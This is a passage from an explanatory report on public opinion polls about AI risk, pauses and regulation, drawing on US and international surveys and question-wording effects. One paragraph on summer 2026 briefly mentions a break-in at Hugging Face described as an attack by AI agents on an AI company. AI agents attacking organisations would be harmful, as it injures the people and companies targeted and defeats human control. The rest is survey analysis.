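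*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys in AI research, warns that even near-synonyms such as "concern", "worry" and "fear" can affect answers. In YouGov's polls, 46% were at least somewhat "concerned" about the possibility of AI ending the human race. When Elsey and Moss asked how much people "worry" in daily life about the negative effects of AI, only 28% said a fair amount or more, although the question covered every kind of harm. Elsey and Moss point out that a "concerned" respondent might mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it makes them anxious.

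The time frame in the question also changes the answer. YouGov gave no date and found that 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The two pollsters used different answer labels, but the 22% and 9% come from the same people using the same scale. A pollster could make the public look alarmed or calm by choosing between those two time frames.

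### Rating one proposal or choosing between several

When people rate proposals one at a time, they hardly distinguish between mild and severe ones. In the AIMS supplement, the average rating was 4.90 for government regulation that slows AI and 4.66 for a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. Bullock and colleagues also found that people who favoured slowing AI tended to favour bans (the scores had a correlation of 0.64). They used separate ratings so that people could express mixed preferences instead of committing to one policy.

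When a survey makes respondents choose between options, support for one option depends on the others offered. This is why the AI Policy Institute's conditional ban won 63% against no regulation but only 21% against mandatory safeguards, the largest change of this kind.

Questions about likelihood show a comparable drop. In a YouGov poll, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. These answers are compatible because a person can think several disasters are likely but name only one as the most likely.

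The wording of each option matters too. AI Impacts lists several questions from 2023 in which people chose between caution and speed:

- Ipsos asked which was the bigger risk. 75% chose "unchecked development of AI" and 21% chose government regulation that slows development.
- Data for Progress gave a message in favour of slowing AI and a message against it. 56% agreed with the former and 35% with the latter.
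- The AI Policy Institute found 82% for going "slowly and deliberately" and 8% for speeding up, after respondents had read brief arguments.

"Unchecked" and "deliberately" both make caution sound sensible before respondents have considered the subject. Few people want anything important to go unchecked. The Data for Progress question also included a message for the other side, and the cautious side's lead was much smaller.

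The AI Policy Institute also asked a version of the question in which people chose between slowing AI "development and deployment" and speeding up both. AI Impacts reports that 72% chose slowing and 12% chose speeding up. Another published account of the institute's questions reports 72% to 8%, and 72% to 15% for a more detailed version. If the second account is right, the extra detail left support for slowing unchanged but led some undecided people to favour speed. That conclusion is weak because the two accounts conflict, but in every version at least 72% chose the cautious option and no more than 15% chose the other.

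The majority favoring caution shrank when the question also mentioned stopping AI progress. When the institute asked whether it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", 62% agreed and 26% disagreed. The question didn't let respondents support a slowdown without also supporting a halt.

### What would isolate the word "until"?

The AI Policy Institute's polls show a 15-point difference between bans with and without a condition, but they were taken seventeen months apart, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the wording.

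*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes an experiment with a more suitable design. The researchers asked respondents to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel or perceive things. Respondents then rated their support for the project. One group was told that the project had safeguards, another that it had none, and a control group was told nothing about them. The control group matters because people may assume that safeguards exist unless told otherwise. If so, mentioning safeguards would change support little, while ruling them out would reduce it.

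That scenario is too unusual to predict how people would answer questions about superintelligence, but a pollster could copy the design. The pollster would ask one group about a ban on developing superintelligence "until it is proven safe", a second group about a ban "whatever the evidence", and a control group about just "a ban". If the control group answered like the first group, that would mean most people already assume a ban could end.

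### Which changes matter most?

The table orders the comparisons by size. The row for identical wording shows how much two polls can differ even when the question is the same.

| What changed | Answers compared | Difference in points | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alternative to a conditional ban | No regulation 63%; mandatory safeguards 21% (AI Policy Institute) | 42 | Probably the same people |
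| Rating AI's likelihood of ending humanity, or choosing one likeliest cause | 44% (YouGov); 4% (Elsey and Moss) | 40 | Separate polls |
| More gradations around a middle answer | "Equal" good and harm 46% (Monmouth); 19% (Elsey and Moss) | 27 | Separate polls |
| A condition for ending a ban | Without 48%; with 63% (AI Policy Institute) | 15 | Separate polls |
| A softer cue and a neutral answer | 60% (YouGov); 51% (Elsey and Moss) | 9 | Separate polls |
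| Identical wording, with other questions before it | 69% and 61% (YouGov) | 8 | Separate polls |
| Mentioning the open letter and its reasons | 57% and 61% (YouGov) | 4 | Random groups |
| The supporters' case or the critics' case | 69% and 66% (Anthis and colleagues) | 3 | Probably the same people |
| Adding critics to the supporters' case | 61% and 60% (YouGov) | 1 | Random groups |
| "Agree" or "support" | 59% and 58% (Rethink Priorities) | 1 | The same people |
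| "AI", "robots" or both | No significant difference (GovAI) | – | Separate groups |

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, would come near the bottom of the table, at about 4 points for the AIMS statement on regulation. Naming authorities has no separate row because YouGov introduced the technology leaders and their fears together, so the two effects can't be separated. The 8-point difference between polls with identical wording is not an upper limit on the effect of question order, which could have been larger but partly offset by other differences between the polls.

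The smallest differences in the table come from the best-controlled comparisons. This is partly because separate polls differ in other ways too, which can make a change of wording seem to matter more than it does. But the experimenters also made only small changes. They added a sentence about an open letter or replaced one familiar word with another, and kept the proposal and the answer options the same. None of them varied the alternative to the proposal, which is where the largest difference appears.

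A cheap experiment could test how much support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. A pollster could ask 500 people to choose between a conditional ban and no regulation, and another 500 to choose between the same ban and mandatory safeguards. The margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, so a single ordinary poll could confirm an effect anywhere near 42 points.

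## Has opinion changed since 2018, and who holds which view?

Americans have become more wary of AI since 2021, but in the longest series of surveys, most of the change came between December 2022 and August 2023. It is harder to tell whether they have also become more supportive of restricting advanced AI, because pollsters have rarely repeated a question about a pause or a ban.

The earliest detailed baseline is a survey GovAI carried out with YouGov in June 2018. Of 2,000 adults, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Opinion was more evenly split on "high-level machine intelligence", which GovAI defined as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Support for developing it was 31% and opposition was 27%, while 42% took neither side. More people expected such machines to be bad for humanity (34%) than good (26%), and 12% chose the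 worst answer, which mentioned possible extinction.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) covers a similar technology, "AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks". Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults about pausing the development of such systems "until stronger regulations are in place". The survey found that 67% were in favour, 16% against and 17% not sure.

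The two surveys don't show that opposition rose from 27% in 2018 to 67% in 2025, because GovAI and Verasight asked different questions. GovAI asked whether people supported developing the technology at all, while Verasight asked whether developers should wait for regulation, and told respondents that "some experts" had proposed this. Someone who wanted the technology built under proper rules could have supported development in 2018 and a pause in 2025 without changing their mind. Verasight's 67% is also a single reading, so it can't show a trend until someone asks the question again.

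Repeating a question in the same words removes much of the error that wording causes when measuring change. If the wording adds the same number of points to the cautious answer in both years, the difference between the two results is still the true change in opinion. For that effect to stay the same, pollsters must also recruit respondents in similar ways and ask similar questions beforehand. YouGov's two April 2023 polls used identical wording and still differed by 8 points, so even results from a repeated question need to be compared with some care.

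### What repeated questions show

Seven organisations have asked Americans the same or nearly the same question about AI at least twice. Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series. The Sentience Institute ran its AIMS survey in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Its *AIMS Survey 2024* gives the trend in support for banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly survey with Bentley University. Rethink Priorities tracks worry about AI in a large survey called Pulse. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) lists the questions Quinnipiac has repeated. Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI getting out of control. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, has the most recent series, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

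| Series | Answer tracked | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | "More concerned than excited" about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Sentience Institute | Support for a ban on developing sentient AI | 58% (2021), 62% (2023) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Rethink Priorities | Worry at least "a fair amount" about AI | 28% (April 2023), about 44% (February–April 2025) |
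| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Worry about AI getting out of control | About the same in August 2025 as in October 2026 (62%) |
| Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025), 66% (October 2026) |

Pew's 14-point jump in 2023 is the clearest change in the table. It came between the surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, which used identical wording. Pew had changed its question after 2021, when it began with a definition of AI computer programs, but the result barely moved with that change. ChatGPT had been out for only about two weeks at the time of the December survey, and the open letter calling for a pause and a great deal of news about AI came in the months before the August one. That timing makes ChatGPT and the publicity around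 it the most likely cause, though a poll can't prove it.

Since then Pew's figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. Worry could still have grown, because the question doesn't measure how much more concerned than excited someone is. If Dana, the invented nurse, was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now seriously alarmed, she has given the same answer every year.

Quinnipiac's question does show a recent rise in the share expecting more harm than good from AI, of 11 points in the year to March 2026, with a margin of error of between 4 and 5 points. Most of the rise seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4. Answers shifted in a similar way when Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. The share saying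 they do not rose from 37% to 47%, the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%, and the share who felt represented stayed at 5%.

The share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good also barely changed among the poorest households. Among people with household incomes below $50,000, it was 59% in Quinnipiac University's April 2025 poll and 60% in March 2026. Among those with incomes above $200,000, it rose from 30% to 41%. The higher-income group is small, so its exact figures are unreliable, but the overall increase must have come from people with incomes above $50,000.

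Question order may account for part of the rise. In 2025, the question about harm followed several about how respondents used AI. In March 2026, it came soon after questions about how concerned they were about AI and whether it was moving faster than they expected, which could have put them in a gloomier mood. But Quinnipiac found an even larger rise, from 56% to 70%, in the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. That share also rose in Pew's surveys, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and in Gallup's, from 73% to 79% in the last year.

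Demand for regulation has risen less than expectations of harm. The share who told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose only 5 points over the same eleven months, from 69% to 74%. Support was already high, so there were fewer people left to persuade.

In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell for two years after 2023, then rose by 8 points between 2025 and 2026, ending one point below its 2023 level. The size and direction of the change therefore depend on the starting year. Pew found no such improvement in attitudes between 2023 and 2025. Pew asks how people feel about AI's growing use in daily life, while Gallup asks about its effect on society, and someone who is still nervous about AI can come to think it is doing less harm than feared.

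In the Pulse surveys, worry rose mainly before the autumn of 2024. Rethink Priorities compares years using the probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later survey is more worried than one from the earlier survey. A value of 0.50 means no change. It was 0.59 from April 2023 to early 2025, a modest increase, and 0.51 from mid-2024 to early 2025, almost no change. Even after this increase, 56% of adults said they worried only a little or not at all. The other Pulse results also changed very little after 2024. On a scale from −3 to +3, respondents gave an average of 1.2 to the statement that AI poses significant danger and −0.3 to speeding up its development.

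AIMS has the only series in the table about a ban, and its 4-point rise is too small to be clear evidence of a change in opinion. The three AIMS samples from 2021 and 2023 had 3,500 people in total, according to Pauketat and colleagues. Subtracting the 1,099 in the 2023 supplement leaves about 1,200 in each main survey, so the margin of error on the change is about 4 points before allowing for weighting. The AIMS test of opposite wordings showed that people tend to agree with statements, but this should have raised both results by similar amounts. The series also asks about a ban on AI with feelings rather than superintelligence, and people may support that ban out of concern for the machines.

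The repeated questions therefore don't show how opinion has changed on the pace of AI, which the policy debate is mostly about. The closest comparison is between two surveys that both let people say they were unsure. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. In Pew's February 2026 poll, 63% said too quickly and 19% said about right. A real shift from "fine" to "too fast" is plausible, but differences in panels and wording could account for much of the 14-point gap.

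### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change people's minds?

Polls show no large rise in public alarm after the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and the reports that followed. Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share expecting harm from AI was 55% in March and 53% in September, which it describes as little changed. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so a rise of up to 3 points is possible but a large jump is not. Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI getting out of control, which is closer to what happened that summer, and its figure was also about the same in October 2026 as fourteen months earlier.

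Worry was high before the news broke. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a May Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% said AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's 64% in September came from a different panel and a different question, so it doesn't establish a decline, but it shows no sign of a surge.

The incidents may still have affected opinion. Quinnipiac asked about harm in day-to-day life, and a person could take an attack by AI agents on an AI company very seriously without changing their answer to that question. The polls were also far enough apart that concern could have risen sharply in July and faded by late September without any poll recording it.

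Navigator's 6-point rise in support for more regulation is the best evidence that opinion shifted. If each of its polls had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be a little over 4 points, so the rise is probably real. But it covers the ten months from December 2025, and the break-in happened more than halfway through that period. Quinnipiac had already found growing support for regulation by March. The incidents may have made people more willing to demand rules without making them expect more harm. That would fit all these results, but so would a slow increase in support that was unrelated to the summer's incidents.

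### How can party matter and not matter?

Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll said AI was developing too quickly. CBS News, however, says that views of AI do not closely follow party. The 22-point gap is far too large to be chance, so the two reports appear to contradict each other.

In the United States, most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is developing too quickly, though the proportions differ by party. On the issues that divide the country most, majorities of the two parties take opposite sides. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's findings, the political scientist Matt Levendusky calls the relative lack of partisan division on AI "particularly striking" because nearly every other issue is polarised.

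The size of the party gap also depends heavily on the question, even among the same respondents. The results below are from a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| AI is developing faster than expected | 58% | 51% | 7 |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 89% | 78% | 11 |
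| Businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI | 84% | 67% | 17 |
| Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | 29 |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats is smallest when people judge the technology and largest when they judge the government. With a Republican in the White House, saying that the government has done too little is partly a criticism of the President. Saying that AI is developing "too fast" may be too, because AP-NORC asked about development in the United States, where the Trump administration has resisted tighter rules. Most Republicans are concerned, but far fewer are very concerned, so the partisan gap looks larger when pollsters publish only the strongest answer than when they combine the two.

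AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. People who share the first three aims could still disagree about how fast AI should develop if one group cares more about electricity use and the other about China.

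Differences between the parties have also changed. From 2021, Pew found Republicans more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but by June 2025 the two were level at 50% and 51%, according to a Pew analysis reposted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Views of the government moved even more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Because the parties moved in opposite directions, the national share rose by only 5 points.

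The change of president between the two surveys probably explains part of the difference, because people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. But it doesn't explain all of it. In GovAI's 2018 survey, Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than otherwise similar Republicans, and Donald Trump was president then too.

Majorities in both parties favour more AI regulation. Navigator found support among 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents. Independents were the least supportive group in that poll, but in April 2026 Fox News (2026) found them the most likely to view AI unfavourably, at 64%, compared with 61% of Democrats.

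### Age, sex and use of AI

In Pew's surveys, the share of U.S. adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023 because younger and middle-aged adults have moved in opposite directions. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), gives the share in each age group.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
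| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

In 2023 the share who were mainly concerned about AI was 19 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest, but by 2026 the gap was only 4 points. Concern fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, nearly as much as it rose among the young. If about a quarter of Pew's 2026 sample was aged 50 to 64, the group's margin of error would be twice the national 1.8 points and the margin on the change would be about 5 points, so chance could not easily explain the fall.

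Gallup also found that young adults' views had changed the most. The share of people under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Worry about work is probably one cause. The share of people under 30 who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Some of the shift may be due to people entering and leaving the age group between surveys.

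Young adults remain interested in AI. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT (57% and 28%), so wide use and growing distrust can go together. Navigator reports that even the heaviest users want more regulation. In Quinnipiac's March poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI seemed to have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative. Half of them were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, and the Future of Life Institute's survey found a similar pattern. But those who claimed the most knowledge were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives (40% to 22%).

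The difference between men and women has been the most stable. In 2018, 39% of men and 25% of women supported developing high-level machine intelligence, and GovAI found that income, education and experience with technology could not easily account for the gap. In April 2025, 37% of men and 51% of women told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good. In March 2026, the figures were 49% and 61%.

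Women are more pessimistic about AI than men, but only slightly more likely to want more regulation. In the March 2026 poll, 75% of women and 72% of men said the government was not doing enough. Many men must therefore want tighter rules even though they expect AI to do more good than harm. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports majorities for caution in every group, with women and Democrats among the most cautious.

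### Do AI experts share the public's worries?

In 2024, Pew asked the public and AI experts many of the same questions. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI and 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 11% and 51% of the public. Pew Research Center (2025) also found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

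Pew's figures suggest that having more men among the experts explains only a little of the gap between them and the public. Among the experts, 11% of men and 24% of women were mainly concerned about AI. The average was 15%, which implies that roughly three in ten of the experts were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the average would have been about 18%, still far below the public's 51%.

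The gap was widest on personal prospects. Among the experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. Fewer experts were highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs (25%, compared with 56% of the public). People who build or study AI have skills that it makes more valuable, at least for now, so both groups may have been right about their own prospects.

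Experts and the public largely agreed on other risks. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about bias in AI systems, and 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Both groups were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most experts (53%) and most of the public (62%) had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

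The experts' trust in companies varied widely with where they worked. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The public's figure was 59%, almost the same as that of the university experts.

Pew surveyed the experts two years ago, and the public's answers on concern and excitement about AI have hardly changed since. The experts' answers could have changed, because the heads of the leading laboratories have since called for development to slow down.

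## Do people in other countries think the same?

People in other Western countries think roughly the same. On 13–15 September 2026 the polling company Public First asked more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries the same questions for Politico, a news organisation. In the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain, between 45% and 51% wanted AI development paused, and between 31% and 40% wanted it to continue. The American figures in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) fall inside those ranges, with 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing and 22% who didn't know.

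Opinion outside the West is harder to judge because the large surveys there have mostly asked how people feel about AI or whether it needs rules. People who like a technology may still want rules for it.

### What did the six-country poll offer people?

Respondents chose between two positions. *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), topontiki.gr's Greek version of Politico's article, paraphrases the first as the view that AI is already advanced enough, so further development should pause to reduce the risks. The second was that development should continue in order to bring significant benefits.

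The first position combines two claims, that AI is advanced enough and that there should be a pause, but some people may agree with only one. Someone who finds today's chatbots unreliable, for example, may still want a pause. The first claim also makes a pause easier to accept, because people lose little by pausing a technology that is already good. Public First doesn't seem to have said how long the pause would last or what would end it.

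The survey also offered no option to slow down, and in Quinnipiac's poll later that month, respondents preferred a slowdown to a halt. The 45% to 51% is therefore a better measure of a general preference for caution than of support for stopping.

### Is America the odd one out?

Support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Germany. Each country's figure has a stated margin of ±2.2 points, so the difference between two countries has a margin of about 3.1 points. The British and German figures are nearly 6 points apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The American figure is about 3 points from each and can't be clearly separated from either.

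Support for a pause differed far more between Harris and Trump voters in the United States than among the six countries. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% chose the pause, compared with 44% of those who voted for Donald Trump. That 14-point gap is more than twice the gap between Britain and Germany. Trump voters were about as likely to choose a pause as Germans in general.

The United States stood out for its share of people who said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, at 17%. The average for the six countries was 12%, which implies about 11% in the other five. Another 20% of Americans saw a significant risk of destruction and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Yet Americans were no more likely to favor a pause than people in the other countries. 48% of Americans chose it, so at least 15% saw at least a moderate risk without choosing the pause.

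Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the American Abundance Institute, told Politico that the poll fits the usual pattern of a panic about technology, in which people fear a technology before they have much experience with it. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. His argument implies that people should become less afraid as they use AI more. The Spanish result gives this little support. Germany had the lowest support for a pause, at 45%, so support in Spain was at least that high despite its greater use of AI. In the United States, too, Navigator found that the heaviest users wanted more regulation. But one country and one American poll are too little evidence to settle whether use reduces fear, and people may use AI because an employer requires it.

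The poll's timing is a better reason for doubt. Public First interviewed people while the news was covering warnings from current and former Anthropic employees and the company's own call for a slower pace. Respondents in all six countries tended to think such warnings were sincere and not a marketing ploy. Some of the support for a pause may fade as the coverage does. There was no earlier round of the same question, so it is unclear how much of that support existed before.

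### Did Europeans want rules before the headlines?

In a spring 2024 survey of eleven countries, most people in each country favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026, *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*). YouGov later polled seven EU countries, just after political leaders at a summit in Paris had argued for putting development ahead of regulation. Between 55% and 73% of people in each country said effective regulation mattered more than encouraging development (*Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*).

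Britain is one of the most cautious countries in several of these comparisons. It had the highest support for a pause in Politico's poll, and 53% of both Britons and Canadians would accept falling behind other countries in AI if that meant putting safety first. Other English-speaking countries seem to share this caution. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* finds Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States consistently more negative than five countries in continental Europe. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, concludes only that the British and American publics may be more concerned than optimistic, and that this varies between surveys.

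Majority support for regulation is weak evidence of what people want regulated. Sacchi and Buzzelli describe how respondents judged AI at work under different scenarios. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without making firms more profitable, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. The scenario changed answers across the political spectrum, including among radical-right voters. Much of the European demand for rules may therefore concern who gains and who loses from AI, which a ban on superintelligence would do little to address.

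Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, an essay on another nine-country survey, sums up public demand as "rules, not bans". In the Politico poll, more people in France, Germany and Spain chose a pause than chose to continue, but this doesn't refute the essay because Public First didn't offer rules as an alternative. When American likely voters could choose between mandatory safeguards and a conditional ban, they preferred safeguards by about three to one, and Europeans might well do the same.

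### What happened when seven countries judged the same proposals?

The most careful comparison comes from an experiment. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had the survey company Dynata interview 14,239 adults online in December 2025, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and said which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in three respects:

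- the purpose, which was either to strengthen people's safety against harm from AI or to strengthen innovation
- the rule-makers, who were either government authorities or technology firms
- the level, which was either national or international

In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so the researchers can work out how much each one adds to a proposal's chances even though people judge whole packages. Having to choose between two proposals also keeps people from simply agreeing with both. Each person judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of that use.

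Safety had by far the largest effect. A proposal aimed at safety was 12 points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation. The choice of rule-maker and the level each made about a 3-point difference.

The 12 points understate how people chose when the purpose was actually at stake. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so it couldn't influence the answer. If the whole effect came from the other 57%, the gap in those pairs was

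12 / 0.57 ≈ 21 points.

So when one proposal favored safety and the other favored innovation, people chose safety by roughly 60% to 40%. By the same reasoning, they chose international rules over national ones by only about 53% to 47%.

The results by country are less uniform. The table's second column shows average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
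|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but the effect could be chance | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
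| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care less about safety relative to innovation because they hope for growth. They think Brazilians and South Africans are more open to rules written by companies because their states are less well equipped to govern the technology. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't test them because it varied the proposals and not the countries.

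People most liked the combination of safety, government authority and international rules. They least liked the combination of innovation, rules made by companies and national regulation, which Lundgren and Tallberg say is close to the current American approach. American respondents ranked safety ahead of innovation as firmly as most respondents did, so their government's policy seems to suit them poorly.

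Beliefs about AI mattered more than ideology. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, put more weight on safety. Left and right hardly differed, but social position made a clear difference. Safety's lead over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Politicians and officials mostly belong to the first group and may underestimate how cautious other people are.

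None of the proposals concerned a pause, a ban or superintelligence. Someone who wants policing software to be safe could still want companies to build more powerful models as fast as possible.

### Are people outside the West more optimistic?

In general they do, although the surveys look more contradictory than they are. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries polled by Gallup, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. But in Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, no more than 30% of people in any country were more excited than concerned, according to Futurism.

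Much of the conflict disappears if many people are both excited and nervous about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 32 countries, reports that excitement and nervousness are nearly equal and often occur in the same people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products in 2025, while 52% said such products made them nervous. At least 11% therefore gave both answers (59 + 52 − 100). Pew let respondents say they were equally excited and concerned, and people with mixed feelings would tend to choose that answer. A question about whether feelings are positive overall groups the same people differently.

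The AI Index places China and Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic in the world about AI. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, Chinese respondents also agreed most strongly, on average, that AI requires regulation. These views are compatible if people welcome AI but expect the state to steer it. Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government rule-makers in each of the three uses of AI.

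People in some countries outside the West are also worried about AI. Brazil was among the four most concerned countries in Pew's survey, along with the United States, Italy and Australia. In June 2026 Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, several of them emerging economies, what worried them most about the next five years. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers.

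People outside the United States also want rules for AI and prefer safety over innovation, though the preference for safety is weak in India and doubtful in China. These surveys don't show whether majorities in China, India or Brazil would want AI development slowed or paused, because they didn't include that question there.

### How far can answers from different countries be compared?

Translation is the most obvious difficulty, and the two versions of Politico's article show how easily it can change a result. The Greek version says that "relative majorities", meaning the largest group but not necessarily more than half, want AI development frozen. The Romanian version, Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* (2026), says that a majority does. Only the Greek wording fits figures of 45% to 51%. Questionnaires get more care than news articles, and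 Lundgren and Tallberg used professional translators, but some words have no exact match. German, Portuguese and Chinese each normally use one word for both "safety" and "security", so a proposal to strengthen people's safety may have made some respondents think of crime or war.

Awareness and use of AI also vary widely between countries. Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026, and *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) explains that this variation can make a question that is clear in one country confusing in another. One solution is to ask only people who have heard of AI. In 25 of the 37 countries in Gallup's results, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Where few people are aware of AI, such a result describes a minority of the population.

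Online samples make this worse. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) relied on telephone interviews in richer countries and face-to-face interviews in Brazil, India, Indonesia and elsewhere, which can reach people who are not online. Ipsos (2026), in a 21-country survey for Google in autumn 2025, interviewed about 1,000 people in India entirely online. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, also online, interviewed twice as many there, of whom 58% had a high level of education and 5% a low one. Weighting to correct this imbalance made some respondents count as much as 17 times the average. Weights this uneven greatly reduce precision. Given their standard deviation of 2.39, the 2,060 Indian interviews are equivalent to only 2,060 / (1 + 2.39²), or about 310, equally weighted ones. The figure is about the same for South Africa, roughly 440 for Britain and 1,910 for the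 United States, so an effect has to be much larger in India than in America before anyone can be confident of it. Weighting also can't show what people without internet access think.

Careless answers seem to have had little effect on the results. More than half of the Indian respondents failed a test in which they had to select two particular news sources and ignore the rest of the question. If people who weren't reading chose proposals at random, they would make every preference look weaker. That could explain some of India's lukewarm result on safety, but not China's, because 69% of Chinese respondents passed, the second-highest share of the seven countries. Restricting the analysis to respondents who passed changed little.

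People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, so their 5.59 for regulation doesn't show that they want it more than the British do. Asking people to choose between two proposals avoids this problem, which is why Lundgren and Tallberg rely mainly on those choices.

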